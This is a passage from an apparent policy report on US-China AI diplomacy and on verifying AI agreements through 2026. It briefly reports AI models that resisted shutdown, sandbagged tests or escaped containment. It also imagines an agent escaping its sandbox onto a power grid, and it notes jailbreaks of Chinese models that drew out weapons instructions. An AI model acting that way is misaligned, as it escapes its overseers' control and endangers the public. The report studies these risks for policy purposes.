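No second round followed that year, and neither government has explained why. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in late August, the Chinese account of his talks with Wang Yi mentioned another round at an appropriate time but gave no date. Three things probably contributed. The United States wanted to discuss risk and misuse, while China wanted to discuss largely export controls. Relations were poor in other areas, and in July China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The American election in November also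 gave Chinese officials a good reason to wait until they knew whom they would be dealing with, though this better explains why no round took place in the autumn than why none took place in the summer.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside the APEC summit. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that the risks of military AI need careful thought and that its development should be "prudent and responsible". Both governments published these points.

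The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, although the sentences around it do. Siddiqui and colleagues describe it as an agreement on preventing AI control over nuclear weapons decisions, which is a fair paraphrase if "the decision" is read narrowly. An AI system might classify a radar track as an incoming missile, and a second system might recommend a response, leaving a president ten minutes to choose. A human would still control the decision, but would base it on the output of the two systems. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, whereas the American policy of 2022 required human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision.

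The statement also left out conventional and cyber weapons. Biden and Xi did not define human control, arrange a follow-up meeting or provide any way to check compliance. The statement was political and not a treaty, and Biden had nine weeks left in office.

The promise made in Lima added little on the American side, because the United States had already made the same commitment on its own, as had Britain and France. It was new for China, which had not publicly made the commitment before. Neither country is known to have wanted a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself, but officers in both armed forces can now cite the statement against a proposal to automate more of the launch process.

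In Lima, both presidents endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This counts as the year's one concrete result mainly because the others were so weak. The two UN resolutions of 2024 set no limit that either president had to accept for his own forces, and the red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing bound no government. But the Lima commitment covers only one military decision and does not address civilian models that help terrorists or escape their developers' control, which were the focus of most of the year's debate on frontier risk.

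### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for topics the two governments could usefully discuss next. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government policies, company white papers and the technical papers that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own officials and companies. Researchers read every document in its original language and tagged 430 relevant passages by the risk or method of governance each dealt with. Two of them separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

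| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lack information about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias, opaque models, failure in unusual conditions, weak cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities | Testing, outside audits, registration or licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Liability, disclosure, risk assessments, limits on data and computing power, pilot schemes |

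Agreement between China and the United States was uneven on "dangerous capabilities", the category that includes frontier risk. It was quite strong on chemical and biological weapons, although American documents mentioned them more often. Both countries were concerned about AI that writes malware. American documents discussed self-replication and systems that evade human oversight much more, and Siddiqui and colleagues found little recognition on the Chinese side that AI's power to persuade is a danger in itself.

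Even when the two sides named the same danger, they tended to measure it differently. CAICT's safety benchmark put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography, as content that a chatbot should not produce. Under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the question was how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A model that refuses blunt questions but helps someone who asks in small steps might do well on the first test and badly on the second. American and Chinese officials who agreed to test for chemical weapons risk would therefore still have to agree on how to test for it.

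Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the governments discuss testing models for abilities that matter to national security and keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors, for example by preventing the theft of model weights. They would leave the reliability of ordinary products to standards bodies, labels on AI-generated content to industry groups, and newer ideas such as computing thresholds to unofficial dialogues.

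Siddiqui and colleagues caution that common ground is not necessarily where talks would do the most good, and the strongest agreement was on matters that hardly need a summit. Documents also change, as TC260's did when it dropped its reference to chemical and biological weapons. A bigger problem is that 161 of the study's 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The researchers expected American interests in standards, chips and high-level diplomacy to outlast the change of president, but they also quote Vice President JD Vance, who said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

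Their advice to governments has remained more relevant than the American documents it drew on. By 2026, Trump's officials were discussing both of the recommended subjects with China.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen in 2026

Economic officials resumed the talks. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead.

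On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They talked mostly about trade but also about AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

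This arrangement has given the Chinese side more authority than it had in Geneva. Yang ran one department of a ministry, whereas a vice-premier outranks the ministers whose staff would have to carry out an agreement. But the arrangement also ties the AI talks to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, and the talks could easily end if the truce collapses.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of results, includes a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super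 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese list does not use the term. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human experts, so an official who took the American name literally might conclude that the incident channel doesn't cover today's systems.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the aims Bessent set out in New York on 10 November. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgment in command. The two governments would also be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Bessent intended to keep racing to build better models, which these measures would allow. Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might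 cause the United States to lose its lead.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That account doesn't mention the incident channel, a session of the dialogue or any agreement on military AI.

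The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said the agreement meant that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would require a human to be involved even when a drone picks a single target, while the second would let AI run most of a battle once somebody had ordered it to start. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

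If Bessent's account is right, the 2026 Shenzhen agreement goes further than the 2024 Lima commitment because it also covers conventional forces. The evidence for it is much weaker, though, because both governments published the Lima commitment, while the Shenzhen agreement is known only from his description on television. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

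It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they would have an early chance to settle both questions.

### Would the incident channel work?

An earlier pair of rivals shows what a working channel needs. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that said when to use it. The AI channel so far resembles the hotline without the agreement:

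| Question | Made public about the AI channel by early December 2026 | The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents |
|---|---|---|
| What must a country report? | "Serious" incidents, without a definition | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war |
| Who reports it? | Either government, but no named office | Each government, mainly through the hotline if the matter is urgent |
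| How fast? | Promptly, according to Bessent, but with no deadline | Immediately |
| What happens next? | Nothing announced | The country that owns the weapon tries at once to make it harmless |

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments may have agreed on more in private.

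These gaps would matter in the first serious incident. For example, an AI agent that an American company is testing might escape its test environment and spread through the computers of a Chinese power company. Engineers in China would see an attack on the grid coming from American addresses, and their government might reasonably suspect the American military. A warning within an hour or two that this was an accident, with instructions for blocking the agent, could prevent retaliation. Bessent seems to have had this kind of misunderstanding in mind, and the channel could be most valuable in resolving it.

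The company would know first, so the channel between the two governments can work only as fast as the company tells its own government. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Even 24 hours is too long in this case, and a report to California does not automatically reach anyone who could call Beijing. Both countries would need a domestic rule that gets the news within hours to officials who can contact the other government.

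In a second, opposite case, criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals. The Chinese government may not know about the attack and so has nothing to report, while the American government has the evidence but no incident of its own to report. Bessent complained after Shenzhen that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and Chinese officials would probably take a message about the hospitals as another accusation. The channel would handle such cases better if either side could also use it to ask a question and the other had to reply by a set time.

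Each government also has reasons not to report an incident. A report reveals that a leading company has lost control of something, and it may show a rival how to cause the same failure again. Withholding the technical details until the problem is fixed, as with other incident reports, would reduce the risk of a repeat. The report would still be embarrassing, and the other government might still doubt it, since a government that had ordered an attack might also call it an accident.

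A channel also works only if somebody answers, and the call refused in 2023 shows that this isn't guaranteed. In September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but this is separate from the AI channel. An AI accident that looks like an attack would concern both channels, and it isn't publicly known whether a warning sent through one would reach the people monitoring the other.

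The missing rules would be short. Each government could name an office staffed day and night and promise to acknowledge the messages it receives, and the two could agree on a few example incidents and a time limit for the first message. None of this requires a treaty or reveals confidential details of a model. The exact thresholds should arguably be kept confidential so that attackers can't stay just below them, but AI companies would have to know them.

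## How credible the proposals are, and whether commitments could be checked

Whether China's proposals are credible involves three questions that people usually treat as one: whether the speakers mean what they say, whether they can bind the Chinese state, and whether outsiders would notice a breach. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua told the World AI Conference in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", as Singer and colleagues report. Yao probably means it, but he can't order a company to stop training a model, whereas Xi Jinping could give that order without sharing Yao's fears. If inspectors could catch a company that disobeyed, either man's beliefs would matter much less.

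Xi and the Party leadership can bind the state once they decide to, but no official body is clearly responsible for telling them how dangerous a model is. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a policy paper, lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and security bodies with a stake in the question, including the army, but identifies no "clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator" among them. The United States has a similar gap. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and several agencies want to lead it. American promises are also easy to reverse, as Trump showed by revoking Biden's order on AI.

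### What China might want

Early in 2024, Concordia AI staff argued in The Diplomat that China's concern about AI catastrophe is real. In *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*, they wrote that China had "the desire, foundation, and expertise" to work with other countries on catastrophic risk. They cited Chinese safety research, experts' warnings and China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration.

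Better evidence comes from a third version of TC260's framework, published in September 2026 and quoted by MIRI. It describes a "self-accelerating trend" towards AI that improves itself, and covers companies' reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed in tests or broke out of containment. TC260 writes mainly for domestic readers, so a wish to impress foreigners doesn't explain this well. Genuine concern would become a poor explanation if regulators had good tests for weapons-related abilities and still registered models that failed them.

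Other analysts see the proposals as a bid for influence, especially among developing countries. A May 2026 article from the Carnegie Endowment argues that China wants global AI norms to mirror the Party's domestic ones, and compares this with how the United States shaped the rules of the internet to suit its own values and companies. Alex Colville of the China Media Project notes that the State Council's 2017 AI plan put higher international status first among the benefits of AI. Colville also quotes an expert commentary, published with the framework's 2025 version, saying the framework will "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. This reading would be less convincing if China gave up some popularity for safety, for instance by withholding a dangerous open model that developing countries wanted. But evidence that China wants influence doesn't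 rule out that it also fears AI.

A more hostile reading is that China wants to slow the United States or catch up with it. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in The Strategist, an Australian think tank's site, calls Chinese proposals self-serving and aimed at catching up. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg make the fullest case that China also wants to slow the United States. Their case would be weaker if China accepted inspections at home or showed restraint in a field where it was ahead.

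Different Chinese speakers may also simply want different things. Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to have a voice abroad, but believe the experts behind it are genuinely worried about catastrophe. Colville accepts that some scientists may be sincere but doubts they can push against the government's priorities. The explanation that speakers want different things fits the documents best, since TC260 wrote about AI seizing control two months after the Shanghai Declaration left such dangers out. It is also the hardest to disprove, because almost any two conflicting statements support it. It would look weaker if diplomats, regulators and companies all made the same specific commitment. They have moved slightly in that direction, and in July 2026 Xi himself called for measures "to forestall loss of control".

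### The case that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American companies would more or less obey a treaty limiting AI because American courts and agencies would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. Since China is behind in both models and chips, they argue, an agreement that only Americans kept would help it catch up. They conclude that the United States should deny China the technology and move as fast as possible.

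The critics' best argument is that a secret breach would probably be easier to hide in China, which lacks independent courts and a free press. But that is a reason to demand verification, and it rules out all agreements only if verification is impossible.

Their account of China's aims is weaker, because they attack a proposal that Beijing has not made. The Chinese government does not ask for a cap on AI development in any of its main texts, and officials promised WAICO's members that they would face no "unnecessary" limits. Beijing's actual requests, such as open-source models, technology transfer and an end to export controls, would help it catch up without slowing anyone. The proposals that would slow the leading companies come mostly from Western campaigners like MIRI, and from scientists of both countries.

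Dodge and Hochberg also say that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. (They note that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.) That is true of how people use a finished model, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to observe. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on those chips, and a government can enforce such controls only if it can find out where the chips go.

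They also cite the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the treaty's arms limits after the First World War, but lacked the will to respond. An AI agreement could fail in the same way, no matter how good its inspectors were.

### Evidence that costs something

A speech is weak evidence of intent because a government that plans to do nothing can give the same speech. An act is stronger evidence if it requires sacrifices that an insincere government would not make.

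By this standard, MIRI's list of promising signals from April 2026 is thin. Ten of its eleven entries are statements, signatures or press reports about them. The other is the founding of CnAISDA, which places no duty on any developer. The October update has thirteen entries, and the three new ones are also statements. Statements still have some value, since an official can more safely ask for money to study loss of control after their president has publicly named it.

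The same test should apply to Western governments and companies:

| Costly evidence | China | Western governments and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Strict tests for political content, with no comparable test for frontier risk | EU duties on the riskiest models, but voluntary federal testing in the United States |
| Budgets | CnAISDA had no budget of its own in 2025, though its members have money | Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year |
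| Delayed releases | Companies reveal too little about their safety practices for outsiders to judge | Anthropic at first gave only selected institutions access to its Mythos model in April 2026 |
| Access for foreign testers | Anyone can test open models after release, but there is no publicly known offer of access before it | Britain's institute has tested American models before release, but this access is shrinking |

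The West has put more into frontier safety so far, though the last row shows how quickly that can change. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in early September 2026. Later that month, the White House asked for an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British could test them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. If American companies won't reliably show new models to a close ally, China's failure to show its own to rivals is poor evidence that it is acting in unusually bad faith.

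Chinese models' responses to misuse are more troubling. Colville used a three-year-old trick, exploiting a flaw OpenAI had long since fixed, to get models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give instructions for producing anthrax and explosives. DeepSeek's own technical papers report that its model failed up to three times as often as comparable models, including Alibaba's. Colville's trials were informal and in English, while Chinese regulators concentrate on political content for a Chinese public. Still, the trials show that close supervision of companies had not produced even basic protection against misuse.

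A Chinese sceptic could also apply Dodge and Hochberg's argument to the United States. The United States restricts China's access to chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Such a sceptic could easily see an American proposal for limits on AI as another way to keep China behind.

Neither government's lack of restraint proves that its concern is insincere. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that lawmakers in both countries seem to have backed away from ambitious rules for fear of falling behind the other. A government that fears AI, but fears losing the race more, would behave like one that doesn't fear AI at all. Reliable verification would help distinguish the two, because a government that fears AI would then have much less reason to refuse a limit.

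### Accusations of copying American models

Trust between the United States and China fell further in 2026 because of a dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distil other developers' models without permission.

Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, made the accusation in a memo in April. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had acted "likely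 with Chinese government aware[ness]", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies had allegedly sent requests by several routes to get round restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies inferred from the scale that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy, CyberScoop reports.

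Two Chinese ministries replied the next day. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said that distillation is a neutral method used by developers everywhere, including Americans, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that the agencies published no evidence and that many American companies have trained on Chinese models.

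The two replies fit together awkwardly, since one defends the practice as normal while the other suggests that China's success didn't depend on it. The commerce ministry is right that the method is legitimate in itself, but its answer does not address the charge that companies disguised their access in order to break the American developers' terms of use. The American case is weakest on the government's role, because it alleges only "awareness", which is much less than direction, and even awareness was only "likely".

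If the accusation is true, it matters for any agreement that relies on companies to report honestly. At least four of the six named companies signed the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024, and a company that hides who is behind its accounts might also hide a training run. The accusation also weakens part of the sceptics' case. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained on Western models' outputs. If Chinese developers depend that much on American models, a pause in American progress would slow them down too.

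Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, warned that publicly blaming Chinese progress on "illicit extraction" would make technical safety talks harder. Xi and Trump still agreed on the AI incident channel about two weeks after the advisory, but the damage may be greater among the people who test models. A foreign safety team that sends a closed model tens of thousands of difficult questions looks much like a company distilling it, so defences against copying could easily shut out legitimate testers.

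### How a breach could come to light

Most proposals for verification concentrate on computing power, because chips and data centres are physical objects while a model is a file. Suppose that the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain size. Each could combine several ways of checking the other:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and training runs | Figures that contradict sales records, power use or earlier reports | Whatever the company or government leaves out, unless another source reveals it |
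| Records that follow chips from factory to data centre | New chips that disappear on the way | Chips sold before the records began |
| Inspection of data centres | Extra or unapproved chips, tampering, and activity logs that don't match the declaration | Sites that nobody has declared or found |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and large ones in disguise |
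| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, diverted chips and banned research | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff |

Chip records are promising because few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think tracking new chips is feasible for now. Finding existing ones is harder. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

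Inspectors have precedents to follow. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares checks for tampered chips with the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear material. Inspectors could count the chips, read their identifiers and examine training records. They could also rerun part of a declared training job to see whether it gives the same result.

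Satellites are useful only for finding data centres above a certain size. A site with computing power equal to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws around 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in the sample. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government hid its work. They also caution that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis.

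Whether such a site matters depends on the limit. Satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000 H100s. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site would reach the 10^24-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 29 days, but would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it allows more dangerous models, and the danger at any given limit grows as training methods improve.

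Engineers are working on less intrusive checks, such as security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that compare a data centre's power use with its declared work. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide strong evidence, but that a determined state could probably evade them until the technology improves. Even perfect checks could confirm only that a developer had followed the rule, and the rule itself might not prevent the danger.

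Verifying an agreement needed soon would depend mainly on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats whistleblowers and interviews as critical in that case because they require no new technology. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that states could pay whistleblowers, but acknowledges this might look like paying citizens to betray their country. A small, carefully chosen team might never produce a whistleblower, and an engineer in Hangzhou who told foreigners about a secret state project could face prosecution for espionage, as could an American on a classified one.

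### Inspection without espionage

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the kind that required inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the episode to show that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. Politicians decide how much doubt to accept, and opponents of an agreement can always demand more certainty.

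Daley thinks that AI makes this problem worse. An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how a company builds its models and which military projects share the building. The inspected country therefore restricts access, which makes the other side more doubtful and leads it to demand more access. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, since software that spots a hidden training run can also extract secrets from the same data. Daley proposes designing checks that reveal compliance and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected country see what the inspectors recorded, but nobody has shown that this works against a hostile state.

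Some Chinese scholars are open to outside checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua, rejects the common view that China and the United States must rebuild trust before they can cooperate. Dong points out that Cold War arms control used satellites and on-site inspections because neither side trusted the other. Dong calls for independent tests before a model's release, tamper-evident records of what it does afterwards, and cryptography to protect its weights. Verification should be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", Dong argues, and he assumes that states will try to evade it. Dong also complains that American safety standards serve as industrial policy too, but does not propose admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres.

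Sun, also at Tsinghua, is more doubtful in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, expecting mutual transparency on nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term. The Chinese government has not proposed foreign inspection of AI developers. It does accept international inspectors at chemical plants, so it doesn't reject them in all cases, but a chemical plant is rarely as valuable to its government as a leading AI laboratory.

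Dong and Daley, who published within a week of each other, both want scientists to start on the technical problems before governments reach any agreement. An American and a Chinese laboratory could each test the same monitoring equipment on its own small cluster, without admitting foreign inspectors, and have another team try to cheat it. They could then compare how much cheating the equipment caught and how many secrets it leaked.
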